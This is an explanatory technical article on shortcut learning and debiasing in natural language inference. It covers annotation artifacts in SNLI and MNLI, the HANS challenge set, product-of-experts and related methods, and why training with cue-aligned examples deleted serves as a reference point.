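# Testing debiasing methods by removing easy cues from the training data

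## What is shortcut learning, and what should debiasing change?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task using a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A common example is an image classifier that fails to recognise a cow on a beach because most cows in its training photographs stood on grass, and it learned to detect the grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a more worrying case, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

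The misleading property is a *shortcut cue*, or just a *cue*. The *intended feature* is the property that the task's designers want the model to use. *Ordinary training* (called ERM or MLE in papers) minimises the average loss on all training examples without distinguishing cues from intended features. A *debiasing method* changes the training procedure or the data to make the model rely less on cues. Much of the detailed evidence about such methods comes from one language task and from models of 2019 to 2023, especially BERT, a pretrained text model that researchers fine-tune for each task.

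### Natural language inference and its crowd workers

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. The intended feature is the relation between the meanings of the two sentences.

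Most of the work uses two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced SNLI in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They gave about 2,500 crowd workers captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked for three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". This produced 570,152 sentence pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used nearly the same method for MNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone transcripts and travel guides. Only five of the genres occur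 in the training set, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the others.

People paid to write such sentences develop routines that leave patterns in the data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that words like *nobody*, *never* and *nothing* are associated with contradiction, presumably because negating a premise is the quickest way to contradict it. Workers made neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a cause, and entailed ones by replacing a specific word with a general one (*animal* for *dog*) or by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, in any order, for 8.8% of entailed hypotheses and 0.2% of the others. In MNLI, Williams and colleagues found that 48% of development pairs with a negation were contradictions, although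 the three labels are about equally common overall.

The two cues here are "not", which points to contradiction, and full word overlap, which points to entailment. For a given cue, each example is one of three kinds. In a *cue-aligned example*, the cue points to the correct label (papers often call these "biased" or "easy"). In a *counterexample*, it points to a wrong label ("anti-biased" or "bias-conflicting"). A *cue-free example* does not contain the cue.

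| | Cue: negation in the hypothesis | Cue: premise contains all words of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-aligned | A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. → A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. (contradiction) | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. (entailment) |
| Counterexample | I love dogs. → I don't love cats. (neutral) | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. (not entailment) |
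| Cue-free | Two dogs are running through a field. → The pets are sitting on a couch. (contradiction) | Two dogs are running through a field. → The pets are sitting on a couch. (contradiction) |

How an example is classified depends on the cue. The pair about dogs and cats is a counterexample for negation and cue-free for overlap. The absence of a cue can also be informative, because if negation makes contradiction more likely, a hypothesis without negation is slightly less likely to be a contradiction. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built artificial datasets with known cues and dealt with this by giving each cue a counterpart that points to the other label.

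A cue can matter even when it is rare. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MNLI's 392,702 training pairs for full word overlap and found 2,158 cases with the label entailment and 261 with another label. The cue therefore occurs in about 0.6% of the data and correctly predicts entailment in about nine out of ten of those cases. The 261 counterexamples are weaker evidence against the cue than they look, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model can get those right by learning a rule about negation, without changing its rule about overlap.

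### Models that see only the hypothesis

NLI labels describe a relation between two sentences, so a model that sees only one of them should do little better than a model that always gives the most frequent label. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone. It reached 61.8% accuracy on SNLI, where the most frequent label gets 34.2%, and 52.5% on MNLI against 35.4%. Gururangan and colleagues had earlier got 67.0% and 53.9% with fastText, a simple classifier that looks only at words and short character or word sequences. It takes very little machinery to find these cues. (That the simpler classifier did better is a reason not to read such figures as exact measurements of how strong the cue is.)

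Other NLI datasets besides SNLI and MNLI also contain shortcuts. Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that hypothesis-only models beat always guessing the most frequent label on six of ten NLI datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019). Such models do poorly on ANLI, the adversarially collected dataset introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which suggests that these shortcuts depend heavily on how people collect the data.

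A good hypothesis-only score proves that the cue exists, but not that a model with access to both sentences relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong, then ran three strong NLI models of the time on each part. The best of them, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the first part of SNLI and 72.7% on the second. We would expect such a gap if the model relied on the cue, but the second part may also contain more pairs that are difficult or ambiguous for other reasons. The 72.7% score is also still far above chance.

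### The formal picture

He and colleagues describe the problem as a change between two distributions, P for the training data and Q for the test data. They split the input x into two components: b(x), the features that carry the cue, such as particular word choices, and g(x), the features that carry the intended information, here the meanings of the two sentences. They assume that b(x) and g(x) are independent of each other once the label y is known. The joint distribution then factors as

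$$p(x,y) = p(g(x)\mid y)\;p(y\mid b(x))\;p(b(x)).$$

The first factor stays the same between training and test, p(g(x) | y) = q(g(x) | y), because what counts as a contradiction doesn't depend on who writes it. The cue may be equally frequent in both, p(b(x)) = q(b(x)), but its relation to the label changes, p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)).

The factorisation also explains why ordinary training favours the cue. For a given input, the probability of each label is proportional to p(y | b(x)) times p(g(x) | y), so the best possible predictor on the training distribution P uses both. For example, suppose that 48% of training pairs with a negation are contradictions and that the other two labels have 26% each. Suppose also that the meanings in one such pair are 1.5 times as probable under entailment as under either other label. Entailment then gets 0.26 × 1.5 = 0.39 and contradiction gets 0.48, so the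 predictor picks contradiction even though the meanings favour entailment. If the three labels were equally common among negated pairs at test time, entailment would be the most probable label for the same pair.

Debiasing should change the relation between feature and label, which is where He et al. locate the fault. A debiased model should still read the word "not" but stop treating its presence as evidence of contradiction. Deleting the cue from the input is seldom an option with text, because the words that form the cue are also part of the meaning; nobody can judge "I don't love cats" with the negation missing. For the same reason, the split into b(x) and g(x) is an idealisation. The two overlap in real sentences, and b(x) is unknown unless someone has already guessed what the cue is.

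### Why familiar test data are not enough

An *in-distribution (ID) test* uses data from the same source as the training data, including the cue. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) test* uses data in which the inputs, or the relation between cue and label, differ from training. Geirhos and colleagues show why OOD tests are needed with a toy task in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Three rules solve both the training data and an ID test: look at the shape, look at the location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. An ID score therefore can't distinguish them. When the experimenters moved the objects, a simple network's accuracy dropped to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

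He et al. added a label word to the start of each SNLI hypothesis and varied how often it matched the true label in the training data. In the test data, they chose the word at random. When the word matched the true label in 90% of training examples, test accuracy fell by about 20 points with ordinary training. At 100%, every model was reduced to guessing because nothing in the training data distinguished the planted word from the intended feature.

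Current large language models may also score high on MNLI because they saw the dataset in pretraining. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that all the systems it tested keep much more of their performance on corrupted MNLI pairs than on corrupted ANLI pairs. In sentence-pair tasks, Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43–70% of masked words exactly, which could suggest memorisation, but most of this was copying from the other sentence. The rate fell to 23–35% for words that occur only once in the pair.

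### HANS, and what a better score leaves open

A *challenge set* is an OOD test in which a known cue gives wrong answers. The standard one for word overlap is HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, and it covers three kinds of overlap, each a special case of the one before:

- *Lexical overlap*: the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, in any order, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors".
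- *Subsequence*: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced".
- *Constituent*: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept".

None of these three pairs is an entailment. For each kind, HANS has five sentence templates in which overlap gives the wrong answer and five in which it gives the right one, with 1,000 pairs per template. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" predictions both count as non-entailment.

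After ordinary training on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, it got 95–99% of the entailed pairs right, but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailed pairs for the three kinds, where random guessing would get 50%. It scored zero on pairs that swap subject and object. People also found HANS harder than MNLI (76% accuracy for crowd workers, 97% for linguists), but the crowd workers' errors were spread evenly over the two labels. *UNMASK* (2026) reports the same pattern, with ordinarily trained BERT getting about 10%, 1% and 5% of the non-entailed pairs right. HANS is still used with larger models, including Llama-2-7B in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) and LLaMA and Qwen models in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026).

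Debiasing methods raise these scores. In *UNMASK*, product of experts, which trains the main model together with one that captures the cue, brings BERT to 54%, 15% and 29%, though the first figure varies by about 19 points between training runs. But a model can also gain on the non-entailed half by answering "entailment" less often. LEACE, another method in the same comparison, reaches 50%, 36% and 34%, but its accuracy on entailed pairs drops to 72%, so part of its gain comes from this shift in answers.

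In a subtler case, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training set, and BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. They then held some sentence patterns out of the added data. When the added pairs with passive premises were all labeled non-entailment, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, though it had got them all right before the additions. When they were all labeled entailment, it got every non-entailed passive wrong. BERT seems to have learned a new cue, which label goes with a passive sentence, but its HANS score would have looked excellent if the researchers had not held those patterns back.

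Any property like this that predicts the label and that the debiasing method does not target is a *second cue*. Ravichander and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of them for a real dataset, and a challenge set tests only for those its makers thought of. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. The first in a series of interventions against cues in MNLI lowered accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 56.6%, and it took six interventions to raise it to 62.3%.

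Testing what a model has learned therefore requires control over the training data as well as the test data, and the simplest way to get it is to delete examples. Researchers can delete the examples that align with the cue, so that relying on the cue no longer helps, and see whether ordinary training then finds the intended feature. They can also delete the counterexamples and see whether a debiasing method can still steer the model away from the cue when no remaining training example contradicts it.

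## Why is training without the cue a yardstick for debiasing?

When the training data contain a useful cue, a debiasing method should produce roughly the model that ordinary training would have produced if the cue had been useless. A natural comparison is therefore a model trained on data without a useful cue. Under ideal conditions, one popular method makes exactly the same training updates as ordinary training with the cue-aligned examples deleted.

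### Three ways to discount an easy example

The three methods below begin with a *bias-only model*, a deliberately limited model that can learn the cue but ideally little else. Its input may be only the hypothesis, for example, or only a few measures of word overlap. For each training example i, it gives each label k a probability b_{i,k}. If it gives the true label y_i a high probability, the methods treat the example as cue-aligned and discount it when they train the main model, whose probabilities are p_{i,k}.

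*Example reweighting* multiplies the loss on each example by one minus the bias-only probability of the true label. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used it as a baseline:

$$L_{\text{reweight}} = -\sum_i (1-b_{i,y_i})\,\log p_{i,y_i}$$

If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example has a weight of 0.1. If the model can only guess among three labels, the weight is about 0.67.

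*Product of experts* multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products so that they add up to 1, and computes the loss on the result:

$$\hat p_{i,k} = \frac{b_{i,k}\,p_{i,k}}{\sum_j b_{i,j}\,p_{i,j}}, \qquad L_{\text{product}} = -\sum_i \log \hat p_{i,y_i}$$

At test time, only the main model is used. During training, if the bias-only model already predicts the right answer, the product of the two models' predictions is nearly right whatever the main model predicts, so learning the cue as well would barely reduce the main model's loss. He and colleagues call the same method DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting", because the main model fits what the bias-only model leaves unexplained. Multiplying the predictions relies on the same independence assumption as their factorisation.

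*Confidence regularisation* keeps every example but makes its label less certain. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first train a model in the ordinary way and record its probabilities t_{i,k}. They flatten these according to how well the bias-only model does, and train a second model of the same design on the flattened values s_{i,k}:

$$s_{i,k} = \frac{t_{i,k}^{\,1-\beta_i}}{\sum_j t_{i,j}^{\,1-\beta_i}}, \quad \beta_i = b_{i,y_i}, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = -\sum_i\sum_k s_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}$$

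Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and this is *self-distillation* because both models have the same design. Suppose the first model assigns the three labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With β = 0.9, the targets for the second model become 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. The correct label still has the highest target, but the second model learns not to be confident about it.

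With a bias-only model built on word overlap, confidence regularisation raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left its accuracy on the MNLI development set at 84.3%. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS, but accuracy on the MNLI test set fell by 1.6 points. Utama and colleagues also tried self-distillation without any flattening, which raised accuracy on HANS to 64.4%, so about three of the eight points gained required no information about the cue. We can't tell from these scores whether 69% is close to the best that BERT could do after training on MNLI without the overlap cue.

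### When product of experts becomes deletion

He and colleagues show what product of experts does to a single example by comparing its gradient with the ordinary one. (The gradient is the direction and size of the change that an example makes to the model's parameters.) Leaving out the index i, the logarithm of the combined probability of the true label is

$$\log \hat p_y = \log b_y + \log p_y - \log \sum_k b_k p_k.$$

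The bias-only model stays fixed while the main model trains, so the first term is a constant and drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla \log \hat p_y = \nabla \log p_y - \sum_k \hat p_k\,\nabla \log p_k.$$

The first term on the right is the gradient of ordinary training. How much of it the second term cancels depends on the bias-only model.

Suppose the bias-only model gives the true label a probability of 1. The combined probability of that label is then also 1, and the other labels have 0. The sum reduces to ∇ log p_y, which cancels the first term. The gradient is therefore zero, and the main model learns nothing from this example, as if it were not in the training data.

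If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the combined probabilities equal the main model's own, and the sum becomes Σ p_k ∇ log p_k = Σ ∇p_k. This sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters, so only the ordinary gradient remains.

A perfect bias-only model would be certain and correct on every cue-aligned example and assign equal probability to every label on all the others. Product of experts would then be the same as ordinary training with the cue-aligned examples deleted. Reweighting would give the cue-aligned examples a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 2/3, which is also equivalent to deletion because a constant factor on all remaining examples only rescales the loss. Ravichander and colleagues treat deletion as the special case of reweighting in which biased examples have zero weight.

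At β = 1, confidence regularisation sets the target to one third for each label instead of deleting the example, so the model learns to be unsure about a sentence pair whose meaning may be clear. This can matter when the cue is common. In a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates, the word-overlap model gave the true label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of training examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. BERT's accuracy on duplicates dropped from 88.4% to 85.0% with confidence regularisation and to 80.8% with product of experts. Utama and colleagues think the nearly uniform targets in confidence regularisation gave BERT too little to learn from.

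Bias-only models are never perfect in practice, so they only partly discount the examples they solve. Suppose the bias-only model's probabilities are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the main model's are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the first label is correct. Multiplying them label by label gives 0.45, 0.015 and 0.01, which add up to 0.475, so the combined probability of the correct label is 0.45 / 0.475 = 0.947. The gradient on the correct label's score is one minus its probability, which is about 0.053 here and would be 0.5 in ordinary training. Reweighting gives almost the same result, (1 − 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.05.

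Reweighting and product of experts differ more if the second label is correct, making the example a counterexample. The gradient on that label is 0.7 in ordinary training, 0.665 with reweighting, and 0.968 with product of experts. So when the bias-only model is imperfect, product of experts gives counterexamples a larger gradient than ordinary training, something deletion never does.

A bias-only model can also hurt the main model by learning more than the cue. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer trained a smaller general-purpose network on its own and used it as the bias-only model. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. The smaller network had probably learned much of the real task as well as the cue, so the method steered the main model away from both.

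### The cheating-feature experiment

The label words that He and colleagues planted in SNLI let us compare product of experts with exact deletion. In each training example, they planted the true label with a probability they call the *cheating rate*, and otherwise a random label. They trained BERT and two older NLI models, one of which ignores word order. Their bias-only model was BERT given only the hypothesis, to imitate researchers who suspect that the hypothesis contains a cue but don't know what it is.

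Accuracy under ordinary training held up reasonably well until the cheating rate reached about 0.6, then fell steeply, with a drop of 20 points at 0.9. With product of experts, accuracy never dropped by more than about 5 points. However, these models were less accurate than ordinarily trained ones when there was no planted cue. The hypothesis also contains legitimate information, and the bias-only model had learned some of it.

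He and colleagues then deleted only the cheating examples and trained the models normally on the rest. This beat normal training on the full data at every cheating rate that left any examples to train on, and it was more accurate overall than product of experts with the hypothesis-only model. By the derivation above, product of experts with a perfect bias-only model would have matched training without the cheating examples. The gap between the two results is therefore the accuracy lost by not knowing exactly what the cue is.

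Nobody could achieve this result without knowing how the data were made. The experimenters planted the cue themselves, so they can delete it exactly. A classifier that uses only the planted word can't distinguish a word placed by design from one placed by chance, so at a cheating rate of 0.9 it should give the named label a probability of about 0.93 every time, including when that label is wrong.

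### Comparing ordinary, debiased and clean-trained models

A *clean-trained reference* is a model that receives ordinary training on data in which the cue is absent or uninformative. Deletion is one way of getting such data. If the cue is artificial, researchers can also keep every example and randomise the cue, which Clark and colleagues did with three cues planted in MNLI. In each case, they added a symbol to the start of the hypothesis:

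- *Indicator*: the symbol matches the true label 80% of the time.
- *Excluder*: the symbol matches the true label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always rules out one label.
- *Dependent*: in 80% of examples, the symbol matches the true label with 90% probability. In the rest it is random. A second symbol at the end of the hypothesis shows which kind of example it is.

The test sets contain the same symbols, but the one at the start is random. The bias-only model takes only that symbol as input. The main model is a recurrent network of the kind common before BERT. The table also includes the *learned mixin*, a variant of product of experts in which the main model learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example.

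| Accuracy on the randomised test (%) | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Clean-trained reference | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Product of experts closes 72% of the gap to the clean-trained reference on the Indicator cue but only 55% on the Dependent cue, where the ordinary model had more to recover. Without the last row, the method would seem to work better on the Dependent cue, because it gains 8.6 points there and 6.9 on the Indicator cue.

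Clark and colleagues found that this happened because the main model had learned to subtract the bias-only model's contribution in advance, which biased it against the label named by the first symbol. When the second symbol showed that the first was random, the main model gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, where an unaffected model would give it a third. Reweighting did badly on Excluder because the bias-only model gave the true label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so nearly every example got the same weight.

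Deleting examples produces clean data for the reference only if the cue no longer makes any label more or less likely. If researchers delete every example in which a cue points to the right label and keep all those in which it points to a wrong one, the cue becomes an excluder. In the Excluder column, ordinary training on such a cue scored almost 11 points below the clean-trained reference.

Comparing all three models makes the possible results fairly easy to interpret. If the clean-trained model succeeds and the debiased one fails, the model and the data were sufficient for learning the intended feature, so the fault lies in the debiasing method or its bias-only model. The results for the Dependent cue are a mild case of this.

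If a model trained without the cue and a debiased model both fail, the result isn't evidence against the debiasing method, because there was no success for it to recover. Ravichander and colleagues gave BERT a task in which it had to decide whether the first five numbers in either of two sequences add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13. On test data without the cue, ordinary training and all three debiasing methods scored about 50%, which is chance. On a pronoun task that requires common sense, they scored between 50% and 53%. These comparisons don't include a separate model trained without the cue, so we can't tell whether BERT is unable to learn such tasks or the training sets, with 5,000 and 2,080 examples, were too small.

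If both succeed and the ordinary model fails, debiasing has worked. The result is harder to interpret when the ordinary model succeeds too. In a task about "and" and "or" from the same study, ordinarily trained BERT got 99.9% right on test data without the cue, so it had learned the logic. Yet when the cue was present, BERT's predictions agreed with it 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that ignored the cue. The debiased models agreed with the cue about half the time, but their accuracy on the cue-free test was lower than BERT's, at 90.0% to 99.6%. By that test alone, debiasing would have seemed useless. The test data need to contain the cue in an uninformative form, as they do in the experiments with planted symbols.

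Researchers also use this yardstick outside language. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds artificial cues to chest X-rays and skin images, then trains a ResNet-18 image classifier with guidance from a teacher model trained only on a small curated dataset. It compares the share of positive cases the classifier detects among cue-aligned examples with the share among counterexamples. In several cases, the method shrinks the gap to about the level of a clean baseline. But a classifier that misses the same share of positive cases in both groups would also have a small gap, so the gap should be reported with accuracy.

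Researchers cannot randomise a natural cue, such as word overlap in MNLI, without rewriting the sentences, so they have sometimes used a substitute for training without the cue. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* uses product of experts with a bias-only model hand-built for the known cue as an "approximate upper bound". On images of handwritten digits, however, the paper's own method slightly exceeded this bound for two of the three kinds of planted cue, although it had no information about what the cue was. A debiased model is a doubtful upper bound for other debiased models because debiasing may have reduced its own accuracy.

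### Deletion also shrinks the data

A model trained after deletion has seen less of the cue than the ordinary model, but also fewer examples. He et al. attribute the decline of exact deletion at high cheating rates to the smaller number of examples. At a rate of 0.9, no more than about 55,000 of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs remain. Ravichander et al. also found that deletion deteriorated more than the other methods as the cue became more frequent.

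The usual control is to delete the same number of examples at random, which leaves the cue as strong as it was. Comparing results from training on the full data and on the random subset shows the effect of having less data, and comparing the random subset with the filtered one shows the effect of choosing which examples to delete.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran this control with RoBERTa-large, a bigger successor to BERT, in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). They filtered out the SNLI examples that simple classifiers predicted most reliably, reducing the training set from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS, averaged over five training runs.

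| Kind of overlap | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| Subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| Constituent | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

Filtering raises the lexical overlap score by less than 6 points over training on the full data, but by more than 37 over training on the random subset, because losing two thirds of the data lowers the score by about 32 points by itself. These figures are rough, since the standard deviation between runs was about 15 points for the random subset on lexical overlap and for the filtered subset on constituents. The scores count only non-entailed pairs, so a general shift away from answering "entailment" would also raise them.

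The control can also show that a method is less harmful than it looks. The same study filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, down to 40% of its size and tested an image classifier, EfficientNet-B7, on especially difficult photographs. Accuracy fell from 20.6% with the full training data to 10.4% after filtering, but training on a random 40% gave only 8.5%. The filter had therefore chosen slightly better examples than random selection did, and nearly all of the drop came from having less data.

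A random subset of equal size controls for the number of examples but not for their difficulty. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI more strictly and applied the filter to the development data too, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. The filter had evidently removed some examples that were easy for reasons other than the cues, so the remaining examples were harder as well as less predictable from cues. A model trained on them could fail because of that difficulty.

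Debiasing methods that keep the whole dataset have part of the same drawback, since an example with almost no gradient contributes almost nothing to training. Utama and colleagues traced most of the drop in MNLI performance under product of experts to the examples that the bias-only model could solve. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, asked how many such examples are worth keeping. They left out one word at a time and measured the effect on the true label's score, both in BERT and in a hypothesis-only model. Both models correctly answered the same 5,381 MNLI validation pairs, but in 32% of these they relied on clearly different words. In one pair, the hypothesis-only model depended mostly on *never*, while BERT also used the phrase *never worked* and the word *worked* in the premise.

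Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that discounting all such examples wastes training data, though they note that the different words BERT relies on could be another cue. If they are right about even some of the examples, a reference model trained after deleting them underestimates what a model could learn from clean data of the original size. A debiased model may then beat the reference simply because it learned something from the deleted examples.

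## How are examples with easy cues identified?

How researchers find the cue-aligned examples largely determines what deleting them tests. A rule written for one cue finds only examples with that cue. A model used to score examples can find cues that nobody has named, but it also flags examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. Most of what researchers know about these methods comes from BERT and RoBERTa, even in work from 2026.

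### Rules for a known cue

The simplest method is a short program that checks each example for the cue. *UNMASK* gives each rule as a single line of Python. One rule marks a sentence pair if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words. Another marks a pair if the number of shared words is more than half the length of the shorter sentence.

The *precision* of such a rule is the share of marked examples that have the label the cue points to, and its *coverage* is the share of all examples with that label that the rule marks. In a balanced sample of MNLI pairs, the negation rule has a precision of 53% for contradiction and a coverage of 32%.

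A rule can be written only after a person or program has guessed the cue. It can sort the data into all three kinds of example, because the cue's presence and the label are both known. Its mistakes are also easy to see. The negation rule compares words exactly, so it misses "No" with a capital letter and *nobody*, which isn't on the list. Thresholds are harder to get right. A rule that marks pairs with more than two shared words covers 88.5% of entailed pairs at a precision of only 39%, so deleting the entailed pairs it marks would remove most of the entailment examples from the data.

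Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, partly automated guessing which words sentiment classifiers use as shortcuts. They began with the words to which a trained BERT-based model gave the most attention, then removed words that were also important on another dataset, such as *good* and *terrible*. They replaced each remaining word with related ones and kept the words whose replacement changed accuracy most. The model had wrongly classified one review as positive, but classified it as negative when "Spielberg" was changed to "Lee". A person still has to check the resulting list. After all three steps, human annotators accepted 32% of the top 50 words for film reviews as shortcuts and 56% for restaurant reviews, compared with 2% and 18% after the first step.

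### Models that see part of the input

Researchers can identify these examples without listing the cues by training a partial-input model, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to solve the task. The model can learn any cue in that part, and researchers treat the examples it answers correctly as cue-aligned.

However, some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose the hypothesis-only BERT with 61.8% accuracy on SNLI solved every example that had a usable cue and guessed among the three labels on the rest. About 43% of examples would then have a cue and another 19% would be lucky guesses, so nearly a third of the marked examples would be marked by mistake. Using the model's probabilities helps, since a model that is purely guessing assigns the true label a probability of only about one third.

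A partial-input model also misses every cue that depends on both parts of the input. For example, a hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap because it has no premise to compare with the hypothesis. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this problem in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, A with D meant neutral, and so on for nine combinations. A model given both sentences can get the label from the code words without understanding either sentence, but one code word alone reveals nothing about the label.

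They then looked for such cues in the real data by giving a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was *camera*. Nobody could judge the pair from that word, but the training examples that BERT represented most similarly were contradictions in which a child smiles at a camera. Examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong can therefore still contain cues.

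### Why scores on training data are too high

Researchers usually want to sort the same training set that the scorer learned from. With enough training, a neural network can memorise individual examples and give the true label a high probability even where the cue is absent or points the other way. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, note that a partial-input model would then mark almost all its training examples as biased. Memorisation would also make example reweighting ineffective, because if the bias-only model gives every true label a probability of 0.99, every example gets a weight of 0.01, and the result is ordinary training with a smaller loss.

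Reif and Schwartz address this by averaging the probability that the scorer gives the true label over all epochs (an *epoch* is one pass through the training data). An example that the scorer memorised late has a fairly low average. Reif and Schwartz treat a fixed percentage of examples, those with the lowest averages, as counterexamples. Averaging reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it, because each example still influences its own score.

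Cross-validation avoids that problem. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, used it to look for cues in the text of questions about images and videos. They split a benchmark into five parts, trained the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and scored the questions in the fifth. They repeated this with each part held out in turn, so every question's score came from a model that had not trained on it.

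On VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos of rooms, Qwen2-7B scored 24.7 without video before this training and 42.7 after it. The 18-point gain comes from patterns in the benchmark; for example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". On MMMU, which requires a lot of factual knowledge, the score was 34.2 before training and 33.6 after it. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably because it already knew the answers. A high score without the image can therefore come from patterns in the benchmark or from what the model already knew, and the score before training helps to distinguish the two.

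Cross-validation fails if related examples end up in different parts. Several VSI-Bench questions concern the same room, and a simpler scorer, a random forest, scored 43.0 when questions were split at random but 38.8 when all questions about a room stayed together. SNLI is similar because its workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption. Hand-made features can also leak the answer to the question being scored. Brown and colleagues suggest a simple check for this: shuffle the labels of the held-out part and make sure that none of its features change.

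Removing some examples also changes which of the others are predictable, so the scores go out of date. Brown and colleagues' automatic procedure therefore deletes examples in batches and retrains the scorer after each batch, as adversarial filtering does.

### Small and briefly trained models

A third kind of scorer takes the whole input but has little capacity to learn from it. Amirkhani and Pilehvar use TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT, following a method they attribute to Sanh and colleagues. The assumption is that cues are easier to learn than the intended feature, so a weak model will learn mainly the cues. A related method trains a scorer on only a few examples, so most of the training set is new to it and memorisation is less of a problem.

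These scorers can be used without knowing what the cue is or where it appears, and they can detect word overlap, which a hypothesis-only model cannot. But they can't distinguish a cue from an intended feature that happens to be easy. Their capacity also has to be chosen carefully. A scorer that is too weak will miss the subtler cues, and one that is too strong can learn much of the real task, as a smaller network did in Clark and colleagues' work.

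If the scorer is too accurate, it may make too few errors to sort the examples by. Just train twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model, then gives extra weight in a second training run to the examples that model got wrong. *UNMASK* did not test JTT on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not, because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the examples and JTT did not converge.

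### Scores from the course of training

*Dataset cartography* uses the main model itself as the scorer and records how its predictions change during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, compute two numbers for each training example i. The first, *confidence*, is the mean probability of the true label y_i over E epochs, where p_e is the model's probability at the end of epoch e. The second, *variability*, is the standard deviation of that probability:

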